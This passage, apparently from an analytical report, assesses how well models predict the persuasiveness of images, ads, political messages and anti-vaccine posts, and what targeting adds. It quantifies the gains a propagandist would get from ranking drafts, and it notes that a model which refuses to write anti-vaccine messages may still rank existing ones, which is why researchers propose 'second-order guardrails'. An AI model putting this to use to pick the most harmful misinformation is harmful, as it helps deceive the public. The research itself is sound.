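The correlations also appear to pool all the messages, whose average scores differ widely. Pictures for the message to slow down near pedestrians averaged 8.19, while pictures for "Do squats" averaged 1.70. A model can therefore do fairly well by learning that people accept road safety advice more readily than exercise advice, which doesn't help a health agency find the best picture for a message it has already chosen.

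### What knowing the viewer adds

Adding the viewer's values raised the correlation from 0.23 to 0.25. In the formula r × τ × m, this increases the expected gain from choosing the best draft by about 9%. A sender who knew nothing about the viewer could get the same improvement by making 29 drafts instead of 20. Drafts are much cheaper than psychological questionnaires, and nearly free, so on these figures collecting data on people's values would be a poor investment for an advertiser or a propagandist.

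Even this small gain may overstate the benefit of targeting. Suppose people who value tradition give every picture a higher score. Knowing their values would then improve the predictions without changing which picture is best for them. Targeting helps only if different viewers respond best to different pictures, and the correlation does not separate that from some viewers' tendency to score every picture higher.

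Kim and colleagues also report much larger figures, such as a correlation of 0.95 between agreeableness and the ratings of pictures that show negative consequences. The relationship cannot be that strong among individual viewers, or the evaluator would have done far better when given their personality scores. The figure probably describes averages over groups of people.

None of this rules out a larger effect from better data. The personality test had only ten questions, and a stronger model might make more use of the answers. Other facts about a viewer may also matter more than personality. Raters who already followed a message gave its pictures 5.0 on average, compared with 4.3 from the rest, and the evaluator was not given this information. (Randomized experiments on political advertisements measure the benefit of targeting more directly.)

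That difference of 0.7 points also reveals a weakness in the ratings. The instructions told everyone to imagine that they did not already follow the message, yet those who did still gave higher scores. The ratings therefore partly measure prior agreement, as likes do. They don't show whether anyone later stopped smoking or wore a seat belt, and without a comparison group they can't be used to estimate a treatment effect. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure behavior and plan follow-up studies on a few topics. The ratings may be less useful for studying misinformation because the messages promote actions rather than beliefs. A picture that makes someone want to do yoga may have little in common with one that makes a false claim about tap water believable.

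### Grading the generator

The generator takes a message and a viewer's values and writes a description of a suitable picture, which an image model could then draw. The evaluator scores the description. Descriptions from a version of Llama 3 trained on PVP's highest-rated images averaged 4.77, compared with 4.59 for GPT-4o-mini's and 4.45 for GPT-4o's.

These differences are small compared with the spread of scores within each model, which was more than 2 points. The judge is also a version of Llama 3 trained on the same dataset as the winner, so the two may make the same mistakes, as may Adobe's model and its Oracle. No viewer rated the results. The experiment shows that a model can learn to score slightly higher than GPT-4o with this judge, which is weak evidence that it can persuade people.

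### An ethics statement and an open license

In their ethics statement, Kim and colleagues write that such technology could influence people's behavior and decisions, and ask future researchers to find uses that fit ethical principles. They set out no specific controls on misuse. They also state that the data "will not be used for purposes other than this study".

However, Kim and colleagues released the dataset and code under the MIT license, according to a footnote on the first page. This license lets anyone use, change or sell them for any purpose as long as they keep the license notice. Kim and colleagues may have meant the statement as a promise about their own conduct, but the license does not bind anyone else to it. The raters consented to the use of their anonymized information, which includes their age, gender, habits and moral views. Adobe's team, by contrast, promised a use policy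 and a gradual release for PersuasionBench.

Training the evaluator takes about three hours on a single data-center chip, so a propagandist could afford to rebuild it. The main protection against misuse is that it predicts poorly, but that protection would disappear if someone used the same public design with more raters and a better model.

### From seat belts to gun control

Most of PVP's messages promote health, safety or good manners, but some are not clearly in the public interest. The homeland security topic includes "Do not cross the border", and the advertising topic includes "Use an iPhone instead of a Galaxy to look younger". The rating procedure is the same for all the messages.

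*ImageArg* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) is a similar, earlier dataset of openly political messages. It contains tweets with images about gun control, immigration and abortion, though only the 1,003 tweets on gun control were fully labeled, with small trials on the other two topics. Annotators first rated how persuasive a tweet's text was from 0 to 4, then rated the text and image together. The image's score is the average increase across three annotators, with any decrease counted as zero. Unlike PVP's single rating, this score isolates what the image adds to the text, but it doesn't show when an image makes a tweet less persuasive.

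The models of the time could hardly predict these scores. Given both text and image, the classifier ranked a persuasive image above an unpersuasive one 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. Liu and colleagues still had the model search a set of images for the one that would make a given tweet most persuasive, and it mostly chose pictures with guns in them. The researchers present this search as a starting point for a tool that recommends persuasive images to users.

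ImageArg and PVP use similar methods. Both record how convincing people find a picture in support of a message, and a model can be trained on the answers. A health agency could use ImageArg's before-and-after ratings to choose a picture for a cigarette pack, and a political campaign could use PVP's questionnaires to study which voters respond to which images. Anyone enforcing a rule that allowed "public health" datasets and banned "political" ones would have to judge the messages one by one, because the procedure and the model would look the same.

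### Mistaking a relevant picture for a persuasive one

GPT-4o's poor result on PVP could reflect disagreement among the raters rather than a weakness in the model. In *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, Park and Kim (2025) removed most of that disagreement by keeping only 562 image-message pairs, about 2% of PVP, that four raters had all scored low (0 to 2) or all scored high (8 to 10). They then asked four vision-language models to label each image's persuasiveness as high or low.

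GPT-5 was right 69.6% of the time. It found 99% of the persuasive images, but only 51% of the images it called persuasive actually were. These figures imply that 178 of the images were persuasive and 384 were not, so always answering "low" would have been right 68.3% of the time. The other three models, GPT-5-mini, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, scored between 55% and 64%, below that baseline.

Accuracy can understate a model's usefulness for best-of-N selection, though, because a model that calls too many images persuasive can still put them in a useful order. GPT-5 correctly rejected 215 of the 384 weak images and missed only two of the strong ones. But it also labeled 345 images as persuasive, and the labels don't rank those images, so a marketer couldn't use them to choose which to print.

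To find out what was misleading the models, Park and Kim measured visual features of each image, including its colors, its layout, and whether it showed people, text or the main object in the message. Images with the main object had over three times the odds of being persuasive to human raters, but the models relied too heavily on this pattern. Among images that people found unpersuasive, GPT-5 was more likely to make a mistake when the main object was present. For example, a picture of a cigarette is relevant to "Do not smoke" but may not make anyone want to quit.

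Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. When Park and Kim also pointed out the relevant objects, Gemma 3 labeled even more weak images as persuasive. It helped a little to tell the models to treat a visual feature only as supporting evidence and judge it in context. Park and Kim conclude that the models can recognize what is in a picture but have trouble judging whether it supports the message.

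They also tested whether personality changed the effect of these features. Of 220 trait-feature pairs, only one remained significant after correction for the number of tests. This fits the small gain from traits in PVP, but it is weak evidence against targeting, because they had selected images that everyone agreed on. That would have excluded any picture that appeals to one personality and repels another.

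Unlike Kim and colleagues, Park and Kim name disinformation and manipulative propaganda as possible misuses. They add that even a small effect can matter when a sender repeats it across a large population.

### Predicting clicks on advertising images

Models newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, did no better than chance on a test closer to a marketer's real choice. In *Evolving Creatives with Clicks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models two advertising images of the same product from the Chinese online retailer JD.com and asked which had the higher click-through rate. GPT and Gemini, apparently in their 5.5 and 3.1 Pro versions, were right 48% to 50% of the time. A model trained on 37,020 such pairs reached 58% to 60%.

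An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a correlation (r) of about 0.3, on the same assumptions as for PersuasionBench but with no minimum gap between the paired images. Choosing the best of 20 images would then raise click-through rate by about 0.55 standard deviations. For the general-purpose models, the expected gain is about zero. Pairing images of the same product also removes differences in popularity between products, much as PersuasionBench's pairs remove those between companies.

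JD.com's researchers considered the trained predictors too inaccurate to rely on. Instead, a model suggested edits to existing advertisements, an image generator made them, professionals reviewed the results, and the platform showed them to shoppers. The model then learned from the clicks. In a one-week test with about 20 million impressions, its edits raised the click-through rate by 6.86% relative to the original images, an increase that would take a 2% click-through rate to about 2.14%.

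Gemini, which had not been trained on JD.com's clicks, suggested edits that raised the rate by 5.52%. It could improve an advertisement even though it could not predict which of two finished ones would do better. This may be because tidying a cluttered picture helps on average, even when nobody can predict the result in a particular case. A standard training method that used the same click data raised the rate by only 0.68%.

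An earlier JD.com system shows that a weak predictor may achieve little when it replaces real shoppers. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models*, trained a model to compare advertising images by expected clicks and used those comparisons to guide an image generator. In the 2026 test, this approach raised the click-through rate by only 0.20%. It also differs from the newer system in other ways, so the predictor may not be the only cause of the small gain. Chen and colleagues published their code and trained models, so outsiders can build on the work, but they lack JD.com's ability to test images on millions of shoppers.

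Some models reach much higher correlations because they predict something easier. Ji, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A3*, trained a model on 30,000 advertising images and reached rank correlations with human ratings of 0.88 for aesthetics and 0.84 for advertising appeal. The researchers trained annotators to apply standards set by experts, and accepted a batch of ratings only if it correlated above 0.85 with reference answers. PVP's raters gave their own reactions and were not trained to agree. A high score from A3's model therefore means that an advertisement meets an expert standard, but it doesn't show that the advertisement will sell anything. On JD.com, Zhang and colleagues found that automatic beauty ratings did not fully match the ranking by clicks.

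Online shops also personalize predictions, using past behavior rather than questionnaires. *Progressive Learning from Content to Relevance to Personalization for CTR Prediction* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for Alibaba's Taobao that combines an image with the shopper's search and behavior. When only the picture of a product varied, the model improved a simulated click-through rate by 0.75% over a version without the image content. The gain is small, but Taobao's search system handles hundreds of millions of impressions a day.

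Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Design Your Ad*, go further and generate an image and text for one person. They argue, as Kim and colleagues do, that an average hides individual taste. Their dataset covers the clicks of 1,145,371 JD.com users, about 450 times as many people as PVP, with an average of more than 16 clicked advertisements per person. They judge a generated advertisement by how closely it resembles one the user clicked, but a close match may still fail to get a click, let alone change the user's mind.

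## Political ad experiments: how much targeting adds

It is much harder to tell whether targeting works in politics than in online retail, because a campaign rarely learns whether an advertisement changed anyone's vote, while a shop can see within minutes whether a personalized advertisement led to a sale. The best evidence comes from randomized experiments in which some people see a message chosen for them and others see a message chosen for everyone.

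### Cambridge Analytica and personality-matched advertisements

Microtargeting, or targeting based on detailed personal data, became a public worry after the 2016 US election, when people learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to aim messages at voters, as MIT News recounts in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. No randomized test of the firm's advertisements has become public, so nobody can say how many votes they moved, if any. The UK's data protection regulator examined the firm's records and reported in 2020 that the firm's methods were mostly standard. The regulator thought the predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the firm's training data, and found that some of the firm's staff doubted them too.

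Stronger evidence seemed to come from *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). In three field experiments that reached over 3.5 million Facebook users, the researchers inferred users' personalities from their likes and showed them advertisements written for particular types, such as extraverts or introverts. Advertisements that matched the audience's personality got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than the others.

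However, Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, pointed out that Facebook did not randomly assign advertisements to the members of each audience. Its delivery system selects the people most likely to respond, and may do this more easily for one advertisement than for another. Part of the difference in response could therefore come from who saw each advertisement rather than from how well it matched its audience. The advertisements were for cosmetics and phone games, so even a sound result would be a poor guide to politics.

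### A targeting rule tested on new people

In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) assigned advertisements at random. They trained a model on measured attitude change, instead of clicks or ratings, to predict persuasion from an advertisement and a description of the viewer.

According to MIT News, the work had two phases, both run in online surveys in 2022. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned more than 23,000 people to read basic information about a policy or watch one of many video advertisements about it. The advertisements concerned either the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, or universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Random assignment let the researchers estimate each advertisement's treatment effect, either on everyone or on one group, such as Republicans.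 A machine-learning model can use data like these to predict the effect of every advertisement on every type of viewer, and the targeting rule gives each person the advertisement with the highest predicted effect for their type.

The second phase tested the rule on more than 5,000 new people. A fair test needs new people because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. If 30 advertisements all had the same effect, one would still score highest in the first sample by luck, and its lead would disappear in the next. The new participants saw either the basic information, an advertisement picked at random, the advertisement that had done best overall in the first phase, or the one the rule picked for them.

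On average, the rule's choices were about 70% more persuasive than the single best advertisement. Almost all of that advantage came from one issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) note in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that even randomly chosen messages moved opinion on basic income, while only targeted messages clearly shifted opinion on immigration. The advantage was also smaller in a second experiment, where the campaign used the rule to decide which policy to talk about. A 70% advantage can also be small in absolute terms. If the single best advertisement moved opinion by 2 points, targeting would add 1.4 points.

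Tappin and colleagues targeted advertisements using one to four traits and found that one trait, such as party, worked as well as several. One likely reason is that each added trait spreads the data more thinly. Suppose 11,500 people watch 10 advertisements on one issue. With three party groups, there are about 380 viewers for each combination of advertisement and group. With four traits of three levels each, there are 81 types of viewer and only about 14 viewers for each combination of advertisement and type. A model can pool similar types, but it can't make up for most of the missing data. If party alone is enough, legal limits on collecting detailed profiles would do little to stop a campaign from targeting.

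### When a targeted message can beat a good general one

The most that targeting can add depends on how differently people respond to the same messages. Take an audience of two equal groups and N advertisements whose effects have a spread of τ within each group. Let ρ be the correlation between an advertisement's effect on one group and its effect on the other. With perfect predictions and the same normal distributions as before, the gains over the average advertisement are

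best advertisement for each group = τ × m

single best advertisement for everyone = τ × m × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

The single advertisement achieves 97% of the gain from targeting if ρ is 0.9, 71% if ρ is 0, and half if ρ is -0.5. In this simple case, for targeting to beat the single advertisement by 70%, ρ would have to be about -0.3 or lower, which means that what works on one group tends to fail with the other. Immigration may be such an issue. But *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites research in which political messages usually move different groups in broadly similar ways, which implies a high ρ on most issues.

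The effect of targeting can also differ between voters on the same issue. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, trained a similar rule on reactions to five advertisements attacking Joe Biden during the 2020 campaign. Targeting had an effect among voters who leaned toward neither party, but no average effect among partisans.

### Messages that a language model writes for one reader

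Tappin and colleagues' rule needs finished advertisements and a large experiment. A language model can instead write a new message for each reader from a list of traits, but the message is based on a guess about what would convince such a reader.

Two sets of studies found that matching messages to their readers makes them more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny, Vaid and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages for particular personalities, political ideologies and moral outlooks. Across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, the matched messages had significantly more influence than non-personalized ones. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political ads matched to the reader's personality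 had a consistent but small advantage.

Simchon and colleagues argue that even a small advantage matters at scale. In their simulation, matching advertisements to personality would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. But the simulation counts people as persuaded if they rate an advertisement at or above the middle of a five-point persuasiveness scale, whether or not they change their minds. If ratings are roughly normal and centered near that cutoff, a shift of only about 0.06 standard deviations would produce the same number. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, the psychologist Tom Stafford replotted data from the study and found that the advertisements differed from each other far more than matched and unmatched versions did. Simchon and colleagues later tested personality-matched advertisements with pop-up warnings, in *Warning people that they are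 being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, and the advantage persisted.

Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinions instead. They collected ten facts about each of 8,587 Americans, including age, occupation, religion and party, and had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words, each on one of four issues. Some people got a message based on one to nine of their real traits, and others got one based on traits that were not theirs. A third group got a generic message written without any personal data. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion, relative to people who read nothing.

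| Issue | Reader's real traits | Generic | Wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

The generic message did significantly better than the targeted one on China and NATO, but the two did not differ significantly on the other two issues or on average. Additional traits made no detectable difference, as in Tappin and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes about what, for example, religious Democrats believe, which would explain why its guesses did worse here than a rule trained on people's measured reactions.

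The NATO result also shows that the measured advantage of targeting depends on the comparison. Comparing only real traits with wrong ones would have shown a large advantage for targeting, 5.6 points to 1.0, and missed the generic message that beat both. This may explain part of Simchon and colleagues' result, because their simulation compares matched advertisements with mismatched ones. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* describes a debate experiment (2024) in which GPT-4 received facts about its opponent and outperformed human debaters, but that comparison does not separate the model's skill from the benefit of the facts.

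### Larger samples, smaller gains

Sample size explains some of the remaining disagreement. The p-value Hackenburg and Margetts report is consistent with an average effect anywhere from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of about 0.8 from giving GPT-4 the reader's traits, so their study could easily have missed a small benefit.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a later study, was large enough to detect an effect of personalization. In it, 19 language models argued with 76,977 people in the UK. Some models received the person's starting opinion and their explanation of it, and in some conditions nine further facts such as age and party. Personalization added 0.43 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. Models without this information could still adapt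 to what people revealed in conversation, so the comparison may understate what personal data add to a fixed advertisement.

The same study measured how much a persuasion predictor adds without any personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict changes of opinion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the predictor picked one (best-of-N selection). This increased persuasion by 2.3 points on two open models, about five times as much as personalization did. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

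On models that their developers had already trained heavily, selection added only about 0.6 points, not much more than personalization did. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give similar replies, which would make τ small in r × τ × m. Selection also lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had asked them to say anything false.

Other recent experiments mostly find small or inconsistent gains:

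- In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, but customized ones did not clearly beat a single generic one.
- In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worst.
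- In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), there was no detectable link between tailoring a single message to someone's personality and how that person rated it.

These results fit the small improvement in PVP's predictor when it was given viewers' values. They also suggest that wrong personal data can reduce a message's effect by more than correct data increases it. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, messages targeted using wrong traits did about 3.1 points worse than the generic message. If using correct traits adds 0.43 points, as in the UK study, a sender's data must be right more than about 88% of the time for targeting to beat the generic message. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different formats, but commercial profiles of voters contain many errors.

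In all of these experiments, the researchers made sure that people received a persuasive message. Velez and colleagues instead gave 3,160 registered voters a general-purpose chatbot and paid them to keep chatting about topics of their choice. Many set it up with a summary of their preferences from the assistant they already used. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue against some users' views on basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation at the end moved it by 0.36. Even after the researchers added features that steered people toward economic topics, 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, so the chatbot had no chance to use what it knew about them to persuade them.

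### What a campaign gains from testing its messages

A campaign that gives up on targeting still has to find a strong message for everyone, and its staff are unlikely to identify one by judgment alone. In the study of 172 political messages that Yale University reported, practitioners were no better than the public at predicting which messages would persuade people. Stafford, drawing on an interview with David Broockman, one of the researchers, adds that the practitioners also disagreed with each other.

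Campaigns can instead test their advertisements, and the figures Hewitt and colleagues obtained from campaigns' own experiments allow a rough estimate of how much this helps. (Hewitt worked for Swayable, which ran the experiments, for part of 2020.) If a campaign made five advertisements, it could test each on 1,000 people at $2.50 per person and run the winner. Assume the test asks a yes-or-no vote question that splits the public evenly. With the 2018 spread of effects, the correlation (r) between measured and true effects would be about 0.66, and the winner would be about 47% more effective than the average advertisement. With the spread in the 2020 races below the presidential one, r would be about 0.30 and the gain about 15%. With the spread in the 2020 presidential race, r would be about 0.19 and the gain about 8%.

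The test costs $12,500. If making an ad 15% more effective is worth as much as buying 15% more advertising, the test pays for itself once a campaign in the 2020 lower races spends about $86,000 on showing the winning ad. The break-even budget is about $27,000 for 2018 and $154,000 for the presidential race. A presidential campaign spends far more than that, so even an 8% improvement makes the test worth its cost. These estimates assume that the ad that wins in a survey also wins in the field.

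Targeting by party would make the test more expensive. To measure each advertisement as precisely within three party groups as in the whole audience, the campaign would need about three times as many respondents. The extra expense might be worthwhile on an issue like immigration, but where the groups respond alike, the campaign would do better to test more advertisements.

### Aiming a false message

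No experiment described here randomly assigned people to targeted or untargeted versions of a false message, so the evidence on targeted misinformation is indirect. It suggests that the propagandist with 20 posts about poisoned tap water would get most of the persuasive effect by finding the strongest post and sending it to everybody. Tailoring would probably add a fraction of a percentage point in a survey, and far less in the field. If survey effects were 100 times as large as field effects, as in some 2020 races, a gain of 0.43 points in a survey would become about 43 people per million in the field. However, tailoring with a language model costs almost nothing, so a propagandist with good data has little reason not to try it.

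Choosing who sees a message can matter even when everyone gets the same message. Young Mie Kim's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had more than 10,000 Americans install an app that recorded the ads they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. Some Facebook ads urged people to boycott the vote, and others falsely claimed that people could vote by text message, according to PsyPost's *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout*. The university's alumni magazine, *On Wisconsin*, reports that people who saw vote-suppressing ads were 1.9% less likely to vote than people who did not.

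The researchers compared statistically similar people and did not assign the advertisements at random, so if the senders targeted people who were already unlikely to vote, some of the gap would have existed anyway. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) ran a randomized test of a large digital campaign in 2020 and concluded that even large campaigns probably have modest effects on turnout (*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*). But a false instruction about how to vote may work differently from an ordinary advertisement, because a person who believes it can lose their vote without changing their mind about anything.

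Such a lie helps its sender only if it reaches the other side's supporters. If it went to everyone, the sender's own side would lose votes too, and more people who knew the rules would see it and could object. Tappin and colleagues compared different messages for the same audience, so their design cannot measure what a propagandist gains by choosing the audience.

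## Anti-vaccine posts on Facebook: one prediction, used to spread or to remove

Stories that discouraged Americans from getting vaccinated against COVID-19 provide the most direct test of whether a persuasion predictor could help spread harmful messages. One group of researchers measured how much individual stories lowered people's willingness to get vaccinated. Another group then checked whether GPT-4 could identify the most damaging posts.

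### Estimating the effect of 13,206 links

Many people blamed the low uptake of the vaccine in the United States on misinformation on social media. To test this, *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated how much vaccine-related links had changed the intentions of Facebook's roughly 233 million American users to get vaccinated. The researchers multiplied each link's persuasive effect per viewer by its number of views. Facebook's data supplied the views, but they couldn't run experiments on thousands of links, so they had to predict most of the effects.

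Allen and colleagues first ran randomized experiments on 130 vaccine-related stories, with 18,725 participants in total. Seeing a single piece of misinformation lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by about 1.5 percentage points relative to a control group. They then asked other people to judge how stories would affect readers, trained a machine-learning model on those judgments, and used it to estimate the effect of 13,206 links that circulated in the first three months of 2021.

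The best predictor of a story's harm was how strongly it implied that vaccines endanger people's health, according to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*. A true story can imply this as easily as a false one. For example, an accurate report of a death soon after a vaccination may lead readers to assume that the vaccine caused it.

### Exposure mattered more than persuasiveness

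Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more harm per view than unflagged ones, but they received only 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links in those three months. One accurate, unflagged *Chicago Tribune* story, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting the vaccine, reached more than 50 million users and had over six times as many views as all the flagged stories combined.

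Allen and colleagues estimate that unflagged stories encouraging vaccine skepticism lowered vaccination intentions by about 2.3 percentage points across all US users, 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did. Allen put the effect at roughly 3 million people in an article from the University of Pennsylvania's engineering school, republished by Knowledge at Wharton. That is lower than 2.3% of the 233 million US users, or about 5.4 million, presumably because some people who said they would get vaccinated would not have done so even without the stories.

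The estimate for flagged stories is consistent with the experiments. If the unflagged stories lowered vaccination intentions by 2.3 points per user and had 46 times the impact of the flagged ones, the flagged stories lowered them by about 0.05 points per user. The flagged stories received 8.7 million views, or one for every 27 users, so each view lowered intentions by about 1.3 points, close to the 1.5 points that the researchers measured directly. If each view of an unflagged story lowered intentions by no more than 1.3 points, those stories would have needed at least 400 million views to do the estimated harm.

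The total of 2.3 points is less certain than the comparison between the two kinds of story. It assumes that a headline in a Facebook feed, which many users scroll past, has the same effect as one shown in a survey. It also assumes that a person's tenth alarming story moves them as much as the first. If surveys exaggerate the effects of flagged and unflagged stories by the same factor, the total is too high but the ratio of 46 still holds. The estimate also leaves out posts without a link, including most memes, so it is of little use for judging campaigns that rely on pictures.

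For a propagandist, these results suggest that getting a post seen can matter more than making it persuasive. Choosing a better draft might double a post's effect on each viewer, but one post can reach thousands of times as many viewers as another. A model that predicts shares or clicks could therefore be more useful for spreading vaccine fears than one that predicts persuasion. But Facebook shows posts to fewer people once fact-checkers rate them false, so moderation may partly explain the low exposure of flagged stories. Without moderation, the more persuasive falsehoods might have spread much further.

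### GPT-4 in place of survey respondents

Allen and colleagues needed thousands of participants to build their predictor. In a 2024 preprint, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether a general-purpose language model could predict the results of experiments without special training. Hewitt also led the study of campaign advertisements that Swayable tested. Ashokkumar, a psychologist, led the version of the work that *Nature* published in 2026.

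Their method copies the design of a survey experiment. The researchers give GPT-4 a short description of an imaginary American, with traits such as age, gender and party, along with the message from one arm of the experiment and the survey question. GPT-4 estimates how that person would answer, without directly judging how persuasive the message is. The researchers repeat this for a simulated audience of many such people and average the answers for each message. The predicted treatment effect is the difference between a message's average and the average for the control condition.

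The preprint covers 70 preregistered survey experiments with representative samples of Americans, which measured 476 treatment effects on 105,165 people. GPT-4's predictions correlated with the measured effects at r = 0.85 and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. Some of the published results could have been in GPT-4's training data, so the researchers also checked studies that were unpublished when it was trained. The correlation for those studies was 0.90, so it is unlikely that the model was merely reproducing results from its training data. The *Nature* version, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants, also found a strong correlation and an accuracy similar to that of pooled human forecasts.

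A correlation of 0.85 exaggerates how well GPT-4 would choose between drafts. The 70 experiments cover different subjects and questions, and answers to some questions are much easier to influence than others. A model can score well partly by predicting which experiments will find large effects. PVP's pooled correlations have the same problem.

A better test is a megastudy, a large experiment that compares many messages or programs with the same goal. The *Nature* version includes 15 megastudies with 606 effects. Correlations were lower in these than in the main archive, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

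### Picking the most harmful posts

To test an obvious misuse, Ashokkumar and colleagues then had GPT-4 predict how anti-vaccine Facebook posts would change vaccination intentions. In the preprint, its predictions correlated at 0.49 with the effects measured in experiments. The five posts it ranked as most harmful had lowered vaccination intentions by an average of 2.77 percentage points.

That is nearly twice the 1.5 points that Allen and colleagues measured for a typical piece of misinformation, though the two figures may not cover comparable sets of posts. Choosing the posts with the largest measured effects would have favored ones that did well by luck. GPT-4's ranking avoids this problem because it did not use the measured effects. An average over five posts is still imprecise, since Allen and colleagues' experiments had only about 144 participants per story.

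Without special training on reactions to posts, GPT-4 predicted changes in intentions about as well as Adobe's model predicted likes. If a propagandist used predictions that accurate to choose among 20 false posts, the chosen post would be about 0.92 standard deviations more persuasive than the average one. Under the assumptions used earlier for campaign advertisements, a survey that ranked the posts equally well would need roughly 790 respondents per post and cost about $40,000 for all 20, far more than a simulation.

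The test leaves some doubt about how well GPT-4 would predict the effects of new rumors. The model's training data probably included much of the public argument about COVID-19 vaccines in early 2021, even though Allen and colleagues published their results more than a year after the model came out. GPT-4 might be less accurate for a rumor about a disease or vaccine that nobody has discussed online. Bickley, a researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, warns that simulated respondents may be unreliable on emerging issues and fast-moving events.

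The *Nature* version also tests for misuse. Bickley explains that a model may refuse to write anti-vaccination messages but still help someone find the most effective ones in an existing set. The researchers surveyed 460 social scientists about how they would probably use such predictions and what risks they saw. The article assesses applications such as pilot testing, choosing interventions and identifying findings that need replication, and risks such as bias and misuse.

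Choosing an intervention and misusing the model involve the same calculation, so a predictor that helps a health agency find its best pro-vaccine message will usually also help a propagandist find the best anti-vaccine one, unless the predictor's developer blocks some requests.

### Where the predictions get worse

The preprint also reports much weaker correlations in two situations that matter to real campaigns. The correlation was 0.27 in field studies, which measure what people do outside a survey, and 0.24 for messages that were not entirely text. The table shows the gain each correlation would give someone choosing the best of 20 messages, in standard deviations of the true effect. The first row is an upper bound because it compares effects across many subjects.

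| Test in the preprint | Correlation (r) | Gain from the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey experiments, all subjects | 0.85 | 1.59 |
| Anti-vaccine posts | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Field studies | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Messages not entirely in text | 0.24 | 0.45 |

On these figures, GPT-4 would be about half as useful for choosing a picture-based campaign as for choosing among anti-vaccine posts. Newer models handle images much better, but that has not automatically made them better at predicting how people respond. Recent versions of GPT and Gemini could not tell which of two JD.com advertising images would get more clicks.

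*The AI interviewer*, an evaluation of language models as interviewers, cites a more favorable result, in which language models predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics with about 78% accuracy. This does not contradict the correlation of 0.27, because predicting the outcome of an economics experiment is a different task from ranking similar messages by how much they change behavior.

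GPT-4 was also weak at predicting how a message's effect would differ between groups, which targeting requires. Another study, also cited in *The AI interviewer*, found a similar weakness. When GPT-4 replicated 154 psychology experiments, it recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

Predicting how particular individuals will react is harder still. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) reports on a study in which "digital twins", models meant to imitate specific people, did not yet reproduce those people's views. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (2026) tested whether models given the traits of Serbian participants could predict their reactions to social media posts. The predictions scored 0.29 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.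 The study warns that thousands of such agents could be consequential together even if each is unreliable, because anyone can set them up without training data. They are cheap to set up, but adding agents improves accuracy only as far as their errors differ, and agents that run on the same model will share many errors.

Bickley also reports that GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples, and that it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. The overestimate matters to a health agency deciding whether a rumor is serious enough to answer, but not to a propagandist who only wants a ranking, because doubling every score leaves the order unchanged. Combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, so both the agency and the propagandist would benefit from including human forecasts.

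### Guardrails against ranking

The usual safeguard is for a model to refuse to write harmful messages, but people can still write them elsewhere and use the model to predict how others will respond. Ashokkumar and colleagues therefore proposed "second-order guardrails", which would also stop a model from simulating or predicting people's responses to such messages. They would exempt content moderators, researchers and others who need these predictions for legitimate work. They told OpenAI and Anthropic about the problem before releasing the preprint.

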